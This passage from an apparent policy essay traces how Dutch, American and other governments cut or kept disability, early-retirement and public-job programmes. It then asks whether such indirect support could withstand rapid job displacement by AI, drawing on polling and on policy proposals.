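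Koning and Lindeboom write that the re-examinations were politically unsustainable and ended after two years. Borghans and colleagues describe a schedule that runs until 2001, which suggests that the strict version ended early while a milder one continued. Parliament protected the older recipients, who would have had the most trouble finding work. Parliament could not have known how well younger recipients would do, because the relevant earnings records begin in 1999.

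### Making Dutch employers pay

From 1996 the government also tried to reduce the number of new recipients, starting with measures aimed at employers. The re-examinations of existing recipients continued until 2001, and from 2004 officials reassessed several hundred thousand people under stricter criteria.

From 1996, employers had to pay their own sick workers or buy private insurance against the cost. In 1998 the government added experience rating, which charged each employer for the first five years of disability benefits that its former workers drew. The government lengthened the period of sick pay from one year to two in 2004, and extended the experience-rating charge to ten years in 2006.

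For an employer, these changes made disability insurance a very expensive way to shed staff. If a worker on €40,000 a year becomes fully disabled, the firm can owe two years of full wages and ten years of benefits at 70 percent:

2 × €40,000 + 10 × €28,000 = €360,000

Dismissing a worker after 30 years would have cost the employer about €100,000 in severance pay, whereas before 1996 moving that worker onto disability insurance had cost the employer almost nothing.

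New claims nevertheless stayed high until 2001. Many employers, especially small ones, did not know how the charge worked, and it took two years to reach them. In a study that Koning and Lindeboom describe, firms whose premiums had just risen unexpectedly then sent 15 percent fewer people onto disability benefits. Employers could therefore influence claims, but many did not try until their premiums rose.

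Under the Dutch Gatekeeper protocol, introduced in 2002, an employer and a sick worker must assess what the worker can still do within six weeks of the start of the illness, and write a plan for his return within eight. If he later applies for disability benefits, the benefit agency will consider his claim only if it includes a report on how the plan went. If the employer has done too little, the agency can make it extend the worker's sick pay.

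The share of insured workers starting disability benefits fell from 1.4 percent in 2001 to 0.8 percent in 2004. Koning and Lindeboom cite an estimate that the protocol and some related measures reduced awards by about 40 percent. In an experiment, the agency checked these reports more strictly in some regions than in others. About half of the effect of the stricter checks came from people going back to work while on sick leave, and half from people with milder conditions deciding not to apply. The stricter checks did not push more people onto unemployment insurance.

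A new disability law in 2006 raised the loss of earning capacity needed to qualify from 15 to 35 percent. People with back pain had once been typical recipients, but in the first year officials refused almost all applicants whose main problem was a back, shoulder or hernia complaint. The law also raised the benefit for people who were fully and permanently disabled from 70 to 75 percent of their old wage, and employers did not have to pay for these benefits. People with losses of 15 to 35 percent who were already on the scheme could stay, and they still made up a tenth of all recipients in 2013.

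#### Where the refused applicants went

As disability spending halved as a share of GDP, some people who would once have received benefits stayed in work. The gap in employment rates between men in good and bad health narrowed by about 5 percentage points after 2002. The gap did not narrow among women, partly because more healthy women were taking jobs.

The gap in benefit receipt among men fell further, by about 10 points between 2002 and 2010, counting disability, unemployment, social assistance and early retirement benefits together. If benefit receipt fell by more than employment rose, some men in poor health must have ended up with neither work nor benefits. Koning and Lindeboom confirm that this group grew, and they hesitate to conclude that the reforms directed money to the right people.

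Employers also found a way around the charge. A common fund usually pays if a temporary worker becomes disabled, so a firm can avoid the risk by not offering permanent contracts. Temporary and flexible workers made up 42 percent of new disability recipients in 2007 and 55 percent in 2011, while their share of the workforce grew much more slowly. Koning and Lindeboom suspect that people with health problems increasingly get only temporary jobs, though they have no direct proof that the charge is responsible.

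If firms were passing the cost of layoffs to a common fund, claims should have fallen once each firm had to pay for its own. They did fall, but slowly, and mainly after the government also imposed the return-to-work procedure. Some of the decline probably came from workers recovering earlier rather than from firms giving up disguised layoffs.

### How a shortage of doctors reopened the scheme

A Dutch disability claim normally requires an examination by a specialised insurance physician. By 2022 the country had too few of these physicians, and applicants were waiting a long time for a decision. That October, the government let applicants aged 60 and over skip the examination. Under this fast track, those earning less than 65 percent of their old wage after two years of sick leave automatically receive the full benefit until they retire.

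Jansen, Groneck and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Application and Employment Effects of Reduced Screening for Disability Insurance Benefits*. Among people who had been on sick leave for at least 42 weeks, they compared the change in outcomes for those aged 60 to 64 with the change for those aged 55 to 59, who still needed an examination.

| People aged 60–64 on long-term sick leave | Before the fast track | Effect of the fast track |
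|---|---|---|
| Applied for disability insurance | 39.6% | +1.2 points |
| Received an award | 28.7% | +6.5 points |
| Had a job a year later | Not given | −2.1 points |

By these figures, applicants' success rate rose from about 72 to 86 percent. Many people who would previously have received a partial benefit now got the full one, which gave them less reason to work as much as they still could. The fall in employment was about a third as large as the rise in awards, so most of the extra recipients probably would not have been working anyway.

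Between January and April 2023, awards rose by 5.3 points with no change in applications. Between May and August, applications rose by 2.4 points and awards by 7.5, perhaps because workers, employers and officials had learned how the fast track worked. Estimates from the first months therefore understate the later effect of such a change. Applications rose only among women, and awards rose most among people who had earned the least.

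Jansen and colleagues conclude that the Dutch fast track works in practice as an early retirement scheme, although the government introduced it to shorten a queue. It chose older people because they were close to retirement and less likely to work again. The vocational grid in the United States also helps redundant older workers as a side effect of an administrative reform. The Dutch fast track is narrower, because people must be ill for two years before they can use it.

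### The Dutch plan of 2026

The shortage of doctors also led to a plan to abolish the IVA, the higher benefit for people who are fully and permanently disabled. Before the IVA can be awarded, a physician has to judge whether the person will ever recover. An official review found these judgements too complex and recommended ending the IVA for new cases, according to a letter on the government's publications site, Officiële bekendmakingen.

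The coalition that took office in 2026 agreed to close the IVA to new entrants from 2030. A person who had earned €3,000 a month would then get €2,100 instead of €2,250. The coalition also wanted to lower the maximum wage on which benefits are based by 20 percent, which would hurt higher earners. These cuts were part of a €6.5 billion package, which the government wanted partly in order to pay for defence (Blacquière 2026, *Kabinet en vakbonden in de clinch over sociale zekerheid*).

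Current IVA recipients were to keep the higher rate, but the plan still met opposition almost at once. Unions, which had already forced the government to drop a rise in the state pension age, threatened strikes over the benefit cuts. In parliament, the governing liberal party VVD argued that the cuts would get more people into work. Parties of both left and right replied that many recipients could not work at all, according to Nieuws.nl's *VVD botst met Kamer over bezuinigingen sociale zekerheid* (2026). The minister, Hans Vijlbrief, needed the unions' agreement and a majority in parliament, which his minority government did not have.

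In August, Vijlbrief told parliament in a letter on the Ministerie van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid's *Evaluatie Wet werk en inkomen naar arbeidsvermogen (Wet WIA)* (2026) that the changes would not go ahead for now in the proposed form. On 29 September the government removed the planned savings from its budget. The union federation FNV announced in *Vakbonden* (2026) that the cuts had been dropped entirely and that it was suspending its strikes. Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet* (2026) reported more cautiously that the government had removed the cuts from the budget for that year and wanted a wider agreement with unions and employers.

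Talks were still going on in November, so the IVA still exists. Vijlbrief expected quick results on reforming disability insurance and insisted that he was not trying to save money, according to Dagblad010's *Minister Vijlbrief verwacht 'snelle resultaten' rond de WIA* (2026). Even without the savings, the shortage of doctors gives the government a reason to change the IVA.

### Early retirement

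Governments have usually closed early retirement schemes by gradually raising the entry age. France did this after 2008 with its exemption from job search, and Germany did it with the pension that long-term unemployed people could draw at 60. German reforms in the 1990s gradually raised the age for the full pension to 65 and cut the pension by 3.6 percent for each year someone claimed early. People born after 1951 cannot claim this pension. The German employment agency also stopped subsidising new partial retirement agreements at the end of 2009, though firms and unions can still pay for their own.

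These closures have lasted, but Germany later opened another early route. Since 2014, people with 45 years of contributions have been able to retire early without a pension reduction, at first from the age of 63. Unemployment in the last two years before the pension generally does not count toward the 45 years. This rule is meant to keep firms from dismissing workers at 61 and leaving them on unemployment insurance until 63.

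In 1974 Belgium introduced a scheme that topped up the unemployment benefits of dismissed older workers. It raised the scheme's minimum age from 60 to 62 in 2015 and closed it to almost all new entrants in 2025, with an exception for people with serious health problems. Those already in the scheme kept their payments. Austria has subsidised partial retirement, in which older employees work fewer hours and their pay falls by proportionally less than their hours. From 2026 it is gradually shortening the maximum period for new participants from five years to three.

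It is too early to know where the Belgians and Austrians who miss out will go, but the earlier closures that Borghans and colleagues review suggest that not all of them will end up working. When Sweden stopped using disability insurance as a route to early retirement for people aged 60 to 64, they moved to other benefits over the next two to three years instead of working more. When the Netherlands made older unemployed people look for work, more of them moved to disability insurance. When Austria tightened its disability test for men aged 55 and 56, some worked more, but others went onto unemployment benefit or sick leave.

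Austria has kept its change and tightened the rules further. The easier disability test applied from age 55 during the steel crisis and now applies from 60, according to Jansen and colleagues.

### Public jobs

The Works Progress Administration closed in 1943, when war production had given most of its workers other jobs. It had always depended on Congress voting new money, so its opponents could wait until it was no longer needed, without having to repeal anything.

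CETA's public service jobs ended in 1981 under much worse conditions. Unemployment was rising, and many participants left without work went onto public assistance. Few powerful people defended the programme. Press reports of fraud had damaged its reputation, and after 1978 cities could no longer use it to hire the workers they most wanted. That restriction directed the jobs to people in greater need, but the programme probably also lost its best-connected supporters as a result.

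Austria's Aktion 20,000 also ended for political reasons, when a new government closed it to further applicants. No current participant lost a job, and the people who would have applied later could not have known that the closure affected them.

Ordinary public payrolls have no closing date and are hard to shrink. A government has to identify the surplus posts, although the clerks in them do the same work as everyone else. Alesina, Danninger and Rostagno estimated that half of the southern Italian public wage bill was a subsidy, but they could not identify from this which posts were surplus. The government also has to dismiss permanent employees or wait decades for them to retire, and persuade residents that an office with fewer clerks will serve them as well.

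### Why some closures lasted

| Attempt | Who stood to lose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US disability reviews, 1981–84 | Current recipients | Reversed |
| US limit on family benefits, 1980 | New recipients | Lasted |
| Dutch re-examinations, 1993 | Current recipients | Softened for the older ones |
| Dutch employer charges and checks, 1996–2006 | Employers and new applicants | Lasted, with an exception for over-60s from 2022 |
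| End of CETA jobs, 1981 | Current workers | Lasted |
| US draft rule on age, 2025 | New applicants | Abandoned |
| Belgian early retirement closure, 2025 | New applicants | In force |
| Dutch benefit cuts, 2026 | Mainly new recipients and people with higher former wages | Withdrawn, with talks continuing |

Closures seem more likely to last when they spare current recipients. The 2006 Dutch law applied only to new claims and survived, although the government was separately reassessing many current recipients at the time. The American reviews threatened current recipients and failed. But two other American cuts lasted even though they affected people already in the programmes. CETA's workers lost their jobs permanently, and in 1996 Congress stopped accepting drug and alcohol addiction as grounds for disability benefits, an exclusion that still applies. Employment rose by 22 percentage points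 among those who lost their benefits, according to a study that Borghans and colleagues cite.

People with addictions attract little public sympathy, and CETA's workers had no legal right to a job. SSDI recipients, by contrast, have a legal right to their benefits and can go to court to keep them. Thousands did so in the early 1980s, and their victories stopped the reviews in one state after another before Congress acted. Legal rights therefore probably explain part of what looks like a general reluctance to hurt current recipients.

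The American draft rule and the Dutch plan for the IVA both protected people already on the benefit, yet both failed within a year of becoming public. They count against the idea that governments can safely cut benefits for future claimants. In each case, it was easy to see who would lose. Manual workers in their fifties knew that they might need SSDI soon, and the Dutch press had warned that people with terminal cancer or paralysis would be worse off. A cut to a benefit formula that takes effect over many years does not create such an easily identified group of losers.

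Organised defenders of these programmes mattered in both countries, but they do not always win. Dutch unions were also strong in 2006, when a law took benefits from people with milder conditions. The same law paid more to the most severely disabled, so opponents could not easily portray it as an attack on the sick. The 2026 plan would have removed the more generous part of that law and kept the strict part.

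Charging employers did more to make the Dutch reforms effective than to protect them politically. Employers' organisations complained that the risks were too large, but the government kept the charge. The reforms may have lasted partly because the charges and checks did not end anyone's existing benefit. They worked through thousands of return-to-work plans, so a worker who recovered after five months did not go on to apply and be refused. Employers could also avoid some of the cost by hiring temporary workers, who had less power to object.

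Whether a cut lasts seems to depend less on how accurately it is targeted than one might hope. The American reviews stopped many benefits that judges later restored, so the reviews deserved much of the criticism. The Dutch re-examinations led many people back to work, but parliament still softened them. Eight cases are too few to separate these influences, particularly since several usually appear together.

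Keeping the text of a planned cut secret does little to protect it once the public learns of the plan. The American rule on age failed before anyone outside the government had read it. Cuts that require no announcement can last much longer. When the Social Security Administration retrained its judges in 2008, they approved fewer appeals, and no comparable revolt followed. The old list of jobs has a similar effect without any new decision, because each year that officials keep using it, they can refuse more people by citing work that employers no longer offer.

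## Whether indirect support could survive mass displacement by AI

Most of the programmes that governments tried to cut had grown over ten or twenty years, as particular industries declined. AI could displace people in many occupations within a few years. A much larger programme would be harder to run and would attract more attention, but it would have more voters to defend it.

### How fast the claims arrive

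The strain on assessment offices depends more on how fast AI displaces workers than on how many it displaces in total. Going by Altindag and colleagues' figures, Americans filed about 2 million SSDI applications a year between 2004 and 2016. Suppose AI displaces 10 million people and 30 percent of them apply. If the job losses are spread over thirty years, they add 100,000 applications a year, or 5 percent. If they all happen within three years, they add 1 million a year, or 50 percent. Offices that could still decide only 2 million claims a year would then have an extra 3 million waiting, or eighteen months' work.

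American unemployment offices faced a similar rush of claims in 2020. Anthropic points out that many states' old computer systems struggled with pandemic claims, took months to introduce emergency benefit extensions and made billions of dollars of improper payments. Disability claims need more judgement than unemployment claims, so disability offices would probably cope worse. They could let the queue grow, which would leave applicants without an income, or they could check claims less, as the Netherlands did for older applicants when it ran short of doctors.

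A surge would also make it harder to present every award as a medical matter. Suppose 100,000 people enter a disability programme each year, and 25,000 of them would be working if suitable jobs existed. If AI adds 100,000 more people who would be working if suitable jobs existed, that group makes up 125,000 of 200,000 entrants, or 63 percent. Even if all of them had genuine diagnoses, voters would have good reason to see the programme as unemployment support. In Coate and Morris's theory, a disguise stops working once voters doubt the stated purpose.

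Voters do not always notice, however. The number of people on incapacity benefits in Britain more than tripled without much public attention, though the rise took about two decades and happened mostly out of sight of prosperous areas. Voters would be much more likely to notice a similar rise over three years, during a public argument about AI.

### A larger group of voters

About 7.1 million Americans draw SSDI. If half of the 10 million displaced workers joined them, recipients would grow from 2.6 to 4.5 percent of adults, and their families would have a stake in the benefit too. Acemoglu and Robinson's model implies that a larger group is harder to cut off, at least up to a point. But there would also be fewer people to pay for each recipient's benefit, with the labour force falling from about 24 people per recipient to 14.

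People who expect to lose their jobs might also defend disability insurance. In a survey by the OECD (2025), a third of respondents worried about losing their job to AI or to someone working through an internet platform. They would have a selfish reason to defend the programme only if they thought they could qualify, and most office workers would not qualify under American rules. Many might prefer a different programme.

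Displaced workers may have less power than one would expect from their numbers. Dutch unions helped stop the benefit cuts of 2026 by threatening strikes, but a strike costs employers much less if AI can do the strikers' work. People who have already lost their jobs cannot strike, so they would have to rely on votes. Steelworkers lived close together and could decide local elections, whereas workers displaced by AI would probably be spread across many cities.

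### Whom voters want to help

Researchers who study "deservingness" find that people judge claimants by five things: how much control they had over their situation, how grateful they seem, what they have contributed, whether they belong to the same group, and how much they need help. *Welfare state deservingness in the era of mass higher education* (Diessner, Durazzi and colleagues, 2026) reviews research finding that Europeans tend to rank elderly people as the most deserving, followed by the sick and disabled, the unemployed and finally immigrants. Disability insurance and early retirement move displaced workers from the unemployed group into the two groups ranked above it. This gives indirect support a political advantage that doesn't depend on deceiving anyone, but the advantage would weaken if voters came to see the new recipients as unemployed.

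Voters could be more generous to openly unemployed people if they blame technology for the job losses. Werfel, Witko and Heinrich (2022), in *Public support for assistance for workers displaced by technology*, told a representative sample of Americans about a worker who had been replaced by technology, by a foreign worker or by another American. Respondents blamed the worker less in the first two cases, and those who assigned less blame were more supportive of unemployment benefits. But the history of trade suggests that this sympathy may not lead to much aid, since respondents were as sympathetic to workers displaced by foreign competition as to those displaced by technology, and Trade Adjustment Assistance, the program for workers displaced by imports, stayed small.

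Displaced office workers may get less sympathy than factory workers did. In October 2024, Diessner and colleagues showed 3,916 Americans pairs of invented people who had recently lost full-time jobs with the same income, and asked which of the two should get more income support from the government. The invented people varied randomly in age, sex, education and parents' background. A degree lowered a person's chance of being chosen by 10 percentage points. If half the invented people had degrees, graduates were chosen about 45 percent of the time and the others about 55 percent.

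The penalty was larger among respondents who thought graduates could easily find another job. It also grew when the researchers told respondents how computers had favoured educated workers in the past. Both results suggest that voters penalised graduates because they saw them as less needy, not because they disliked them. The penalty might therefore shrink if AI left many graduates visibly out of work. People with four-year degrees already made up nearly 37 percent of unemployed Americans at the start of 2026, a record.

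Warnings about AI seem to make voters want government action, but not any particular benefit. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read an invented politician's statement that AI and automation would destroy jobs, others read an optimistic or balanced statement, and a control group read nothing.

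In the control group, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. But support for redistribution, which included higher unemployment benefits and a universal income, rose slightly after all three statements, by similar amounts. The optimistic and balanced statements also lowered willingness to sign a petition on the subject by about 3 points. Battiston and colleagues cite another experiment in which watching AI do the main task of their own job affected workers' support for taxing automation and regulating AI, but not for ordinary redistribution.

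AI was still a minor issue for most voters in 2026. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that only 6 percent of 3,008 registered American voters polled in late May and early June named AI as one of their two most important issues. Voters' opinions could therefore change quickly if many people lost their jobs.

### Jobs, training or cash

Poll results differ greatly depending on whether people must choose one policy or can approve several. For *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026), Blue Rose Research asked 6,594 Americans in March which approach the government should prioritise to protect people from AI job losses. Of these, 54 percent chose creating good-paying jobs, 17 percent chose giving people money directly, and 15 percent wanted the government to do neither. Job creation was the top choice among both Harris voters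 (57 percent) and Trump voters (51 percent).

The wording favoured jobs because it offered "good-paying jobs" but only enough money for people to "meet their basic needs". It did not specify public jobs or mention the cost of either option. Blue Rose also tests campaign messages for the Democratic Party, so it has a stake in finding popular ones. Its results are still consistent with those of a separate survey of 12,000 Americans described in Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*. Asked to imagine a world in which machines did almost all paid work, respondents preferred a job guarantee to a universal income, though consistent Democratic voters leaned towards the income.

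In Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), 1,000 people could choose as many policies as they liked. They most often chose a cash dividend funded by taxes on AI companies and data centres, narrowly ahead of retraining. Data for Progress, a progressive polling group, asked voters about taxing AI companies to pay for various programmes. The table adds results from *AI, the Future of Work, and the Politics of the Welfare State*, which uses the OECD's 2024 survey of more than 27,000 people in 27 countries.

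| Survey | How people answered | Job creation | Retraining | Unemployment benefits | Cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Rose Research | Chose one priority | 54% | Not offered | Not offered | 17% |
| Verasight | Ticked any they wanted | Not offered | 37% | 36% | 40% |
| Data for Progress | Judged each, funded by an AI tax | 74% | 74% | 70% | 59% |
| OECD survey, people who expect AI to take their job | Judged each | Not given | 53% | Nearly 50% | 55% |

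Relatively few people pick cash payments as their first choice, but in some surveys a majority supports them when people can approve several policies. A government could probably introduce a cash payment alongside jobs more easily than it could replace jobs with one.

Retraining is popular, but less so among the people who might need it. In the OECD survey, more than 60 percent of those who did not expect AI to take their job supported it, compared with 53 percent of those who did. Golin and Rauh found that telling workers their risk of losing a job to automation did not make them more likely to plan to retrain, but did make them say they were more likely to join a union. By contrast, Churchill, Vromen and Ruppanner (2025) surveyed 1,035 people in Australia for *Policy interventions for the future of work* and found that those who expected technology to displace workers in general did support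 training, along with a basic income and taxes on technology firms. People may be more likely to support training when they worry about society than when they worry about their own job.

Neither Blue Rose nor Verasight offered early retirement or disability benefits as an answer, so their polls cannot show how voters would rank them against the open alternatives. Netspar's *The support for a physically demanding job analyzed* reports Dutch public support for a lower state pension age in certain cases, and recommends taking chronic illness and heavy caring duties into account. Losing a desk job to AI is a different kind of claim to early retirement. High rankings for elderly and disabled people do not mean that voters would want to expand either group.

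Voters are clearer about who should pay. When Blue Rose offered two ways to fund a programme for workers displaced by AI, 49 percent preferred a tax on the companies that profit most from AI and 27 percent a tax on fortunes above $50 million. CEPR's *Rethinking social protection sustainability* finds that public support for higher taxes and contributions appears to be shrinking across the OECD. Disability insurance and public pensions depend largely on contributions, so this funding could become a political weakness as claims rise.

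### The open alternatives

The most developed American proposals would strengthen unemployment insurance. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* (2026) recommends larger, longer-lasting benefits and more uniform eligibility rules. In October 2026, Senate Democrats introduced a bill that would cover more kinds of workers and set national minimum standards. Benefits could last 52 weeks, instead of the usual maximum of 26, when unemployment reached 8.5 percent (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*).

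Unemployment insurance has the advantage that nobody has to predict which jobs AI will remove. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* warns that special help for one occupation could go to the wrong people, citing the famous but mistaken forecast that AI would replace radiologists. One reader objected that if jobs never came back, support would depend on how a person's last job had ended, so a laid-off worker would get it but a graduate who had never found work would not. Monroe (2026) argues in *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, published by the think tank Equitable Growth, that sweeping displacement would require other policies as well.

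Indirect support could also keep the longer unemployment benefits from starting, by lowering the unemployment rate. In a labour force of 170 million, unemployment reaches 8.5 percent when about 14.5 million people are looking for work. If 3 million of them stop looking and move onto disability benefits or early pensions, 11.5 million remain in a labour force of 167 million, and the rate is 6.9 percent. Just as many people have no job, but the rate is too low for the longer benefits to begin. Economists surveyed about rapid AI progress expected this combination of low participation and modest unemployment.

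Anthropic's framework has a similar weakness. Its main trigger is the unemployment rate, though Anthropic says governments should also watch participation, wages and labour's share of income. The framework has three levels of response, for unemployment of about 5 percent, about 10 percent, and above any historical peak. At the first, it proposes investment accounts for all Americans and wage insurance. At the second, it would extend unemployment benefits and add monthly payments for people who have exhausted them or cannot find a first job. At the third, benefits would gradually move towards a common minimum instead of reflecting former wages.

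The company sells the technology that may displace these workers, so it has an interest in policies that make displacement easier for the public to accept. Some of its proposals would cost it money or reduce its sales. It lists levies on AI use among possible taxes, and at the second level it would support rules to slow displacement if they applied to every firm. But it does not yet advocate any specific tax, and it would have public funds pay for most of the first two levels.

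*Resilient by Design* (Marinescu, 2025) proposes two programmes that could run together. The first would give workers displaced by AI longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance. The second would pay everyone a small "digital dividend", which the government could increase if jobs became permanently scarce. Expanding a payment that everyone already receives should be easier than creating one in a crisis.

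A programme only for workers displaced by AI would have to determine who they were. An accountant might lose her job because her firm lost clients to a rival that used AI, even though her firm had not replaced her with a machine. The Economic Policy Institute lists eligibility among the problems with any such programme, along with the need to persuade Congress to renew it.

Public job creation avoids that question if it is open to anyone out of work. Ramamurti argues that a job guarantee may work better than retraining when there are too few private jobs to train people for. But its cost would appear in the budget every year, and CETA's fate shows how quickly such jobs can lose political support.

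| Proposal | Who qualifies | Who pays | Who would probably defend it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger unemployment insurance | People who lose a job for any reason, under broader rules | Mainly employers, through payroll taxes | Unions and workers who fear layoffs |
| Marinescu's two programmes | Workers displaced by AI, and everyone for the dividend | A tax on the digital sector, for the dividend | Displaced workers for the first, most households for the second |
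| Public jobs | Anyone out of work who accepts a job | Taxpayers, or AI companies if voters get their way | Participants, and towns that rely on their work |
| Guaranteed income | Every adult | Taxes on capital, land, consumption or AI | Most recipients, but weakly while most of them still earn wages |
| Anthropic's framework | Displaced workers first, later perhaps everyone | Public funds at first, later perhaps new taxes on capital or AI | Account holders and benefit recipients, and AI companies while the taxes stay low |

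The last column is a judgement based on who would gain. Unions are the only organised group with an obvious reason to defend the first proposal, and the Economic Policy Institute is developing its series with a technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation. *Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez 2026) goes further and suggests that unions run jobless benefits and retraining themselves. This would bring unemployed people into contact with unions and could give the programme the organised defenders that CETA lacked. But employers and Republicans would have a strong reason to oppose it from the start.

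### When subsidised work is worth paying for

All of these proposals except a universal payment keep some link between income and work. In *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, Korinek and Juelfs (2022) ask when that link is worth keeping if machines make most human work less valuable. They imagine a planner who divides both work and income among people to maximize total wellbeing.

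The planner gives more work to people who produce more. As machines produce more income and human work becomes less valuable, the planner lets people stop working, starting with those who produce little and dislike their jobs. This is because they give up the least output and gain the most from free time. Welfare rules that push the least productive people into work reverse this order.

Some people value a job for its routine, company or purpose. Korinek and Juelfs argue that this alone does not justify a subsidy, because people with a secure income can take a badly paid job if they like it enough. The government should encourage work only if it also benefits others, for example by making politics more stable, or if people underestimate how much it benefits them. In simplified form, subsidised work is worthwhile when

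output + enjoyment + benefits to others + benefits the worker overlooks > value of the worker's free time

Suppose a man's work produces $6,000 a year, he would enjoy the job as much as an extra $3,000, and he values his free time at $12,000. If he had a secure income, he would refuse the job at a wage of $6,000, and he would be right to. Now suppose his working also benefits his neighbours by $2,000 and benefits him by another $2,000 in ways he doesn't expect. The job's total value is then $13,000, which is more than the value of his free time, so it is worth paying a subsidy of just over $3,000 to persuade him to work. If better machines reduce the value of his output to $2,000, the total falls to $9,000, and he should stop working.

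The evidence on health may support such a subsidy. Austrian men who retired early died sooner on average, and few of them can have expected that, so they may have underestimated the benefits of work. The Rohingya refugees seem to have understood those benefits well, since most were willing to work another week without pay, but they still needed somebody to organise the job. Korinek and Juelfs's argument that people can choose low-paid work assumes that someone will offer it, and a firm with cheap machines may not want to supervise people who produce little.

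By this reasoning, disability insurance and early retirement rightly let people with poor prospects leave work first, as the planner would. But many of these benefits stop or shrink if the recipient takes a job, which discourages people who would enjoy a little work. An unconditional income would let them work without losing support.

Korinek and Juelfs would keep targeted benefits while wages still matter and move towards a universal income as most people come to need support, because targeting then saves less. In Akerlof's example, when 10 people in 100 cannot earn, paying only them costs 90 percent less than paying everyone. When 60 cannot earn, it costs only 40 percent less, and officials have many more people to assess.

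### Would voters keep paying people not to work?

The main political objection to a universal income is that workers might stop supporting people who contribute nothing in return. Contribution is one of the five criteria people use to judge claimants. The first people displaced by AI would have paid taxes for decades, but their children might never have had a job. Voters could become less generous with each generation, even though young people had done nothing wrong.

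The OECD survey gives this objection some support. Respondents who thought many people received undeserved welfare were less likely to favour a basic income or higher unemployment benefits, and more likely to favour robot taxes and retraining. A Fortune commentary (2026) on an American poll reports that workers wanted help through the transition more than "a check to sit it out".

But these respondents live in a society where most adults can find work. They might judge idleness differently if few jobs existed, since people are more sympathetic to those who can't control their situation. A payment to everyone also avoids sorting people into deserving and undeserving, and gives most voters a reason to keep it. The size of the payment would matter a great deal, and the editor of The Argument pointed out that people asked about a universal income might imagine $15,000 a year or $50,000.

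Paying people to work would not fully solve the problem of making support last. If voters believed that public jobs produced nothing useful, they would see participants as welfare recipients who had to keep set hours. Korinek and Juelfs also conjecture that society could eventually find better ways to provide the companionship and stability that people now get from work, but no country has tried this on a large scale.

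### Bridge, permanent system or failure

Disability insurance, early retirement and public jobs could work as temporary support if people leave them within a reasonable time. Someone who enters early retirement at 60 moves to an ordinary pension by 67, so a scheme that closed to newcomers would be empty after seven years, but a 45-year-old who entered a disability programme could stay for 22 years. Temporary support of this kind therefore works best if AI mainly displaces older workers, or if recipients can try a job without risking their benefit. The government would also have to count recipients when deciding whether to start open support, or it would keep postponing that support because the unemployment rate was low.

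Disability insurance, early retirement and make-work jobs could become a permanent system if displacement were slow enough for offices to assess claims and for voters to keep believing in them. The Dutch scheme kept about 12 percent of insured workers on disability benefits for more than a decade. To last in a country with shrinking employment, such a system would need money from capital or AI companies as well as payroll taxes. It would still exclude most healthy people under 50, who might vote for something else.

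The most likely cause of failure would be rapid displacement of young and middle-aged office workers. Most would not qualify for disability insurance, and those who applied anyway would lengthen the queue for everyone. If the programme admitted enough people who needed a different kind of help, a government might tighten the medical test for all claimants. People too ill to do any job would then have to prove it again, as many Americans did in the early 1980s.
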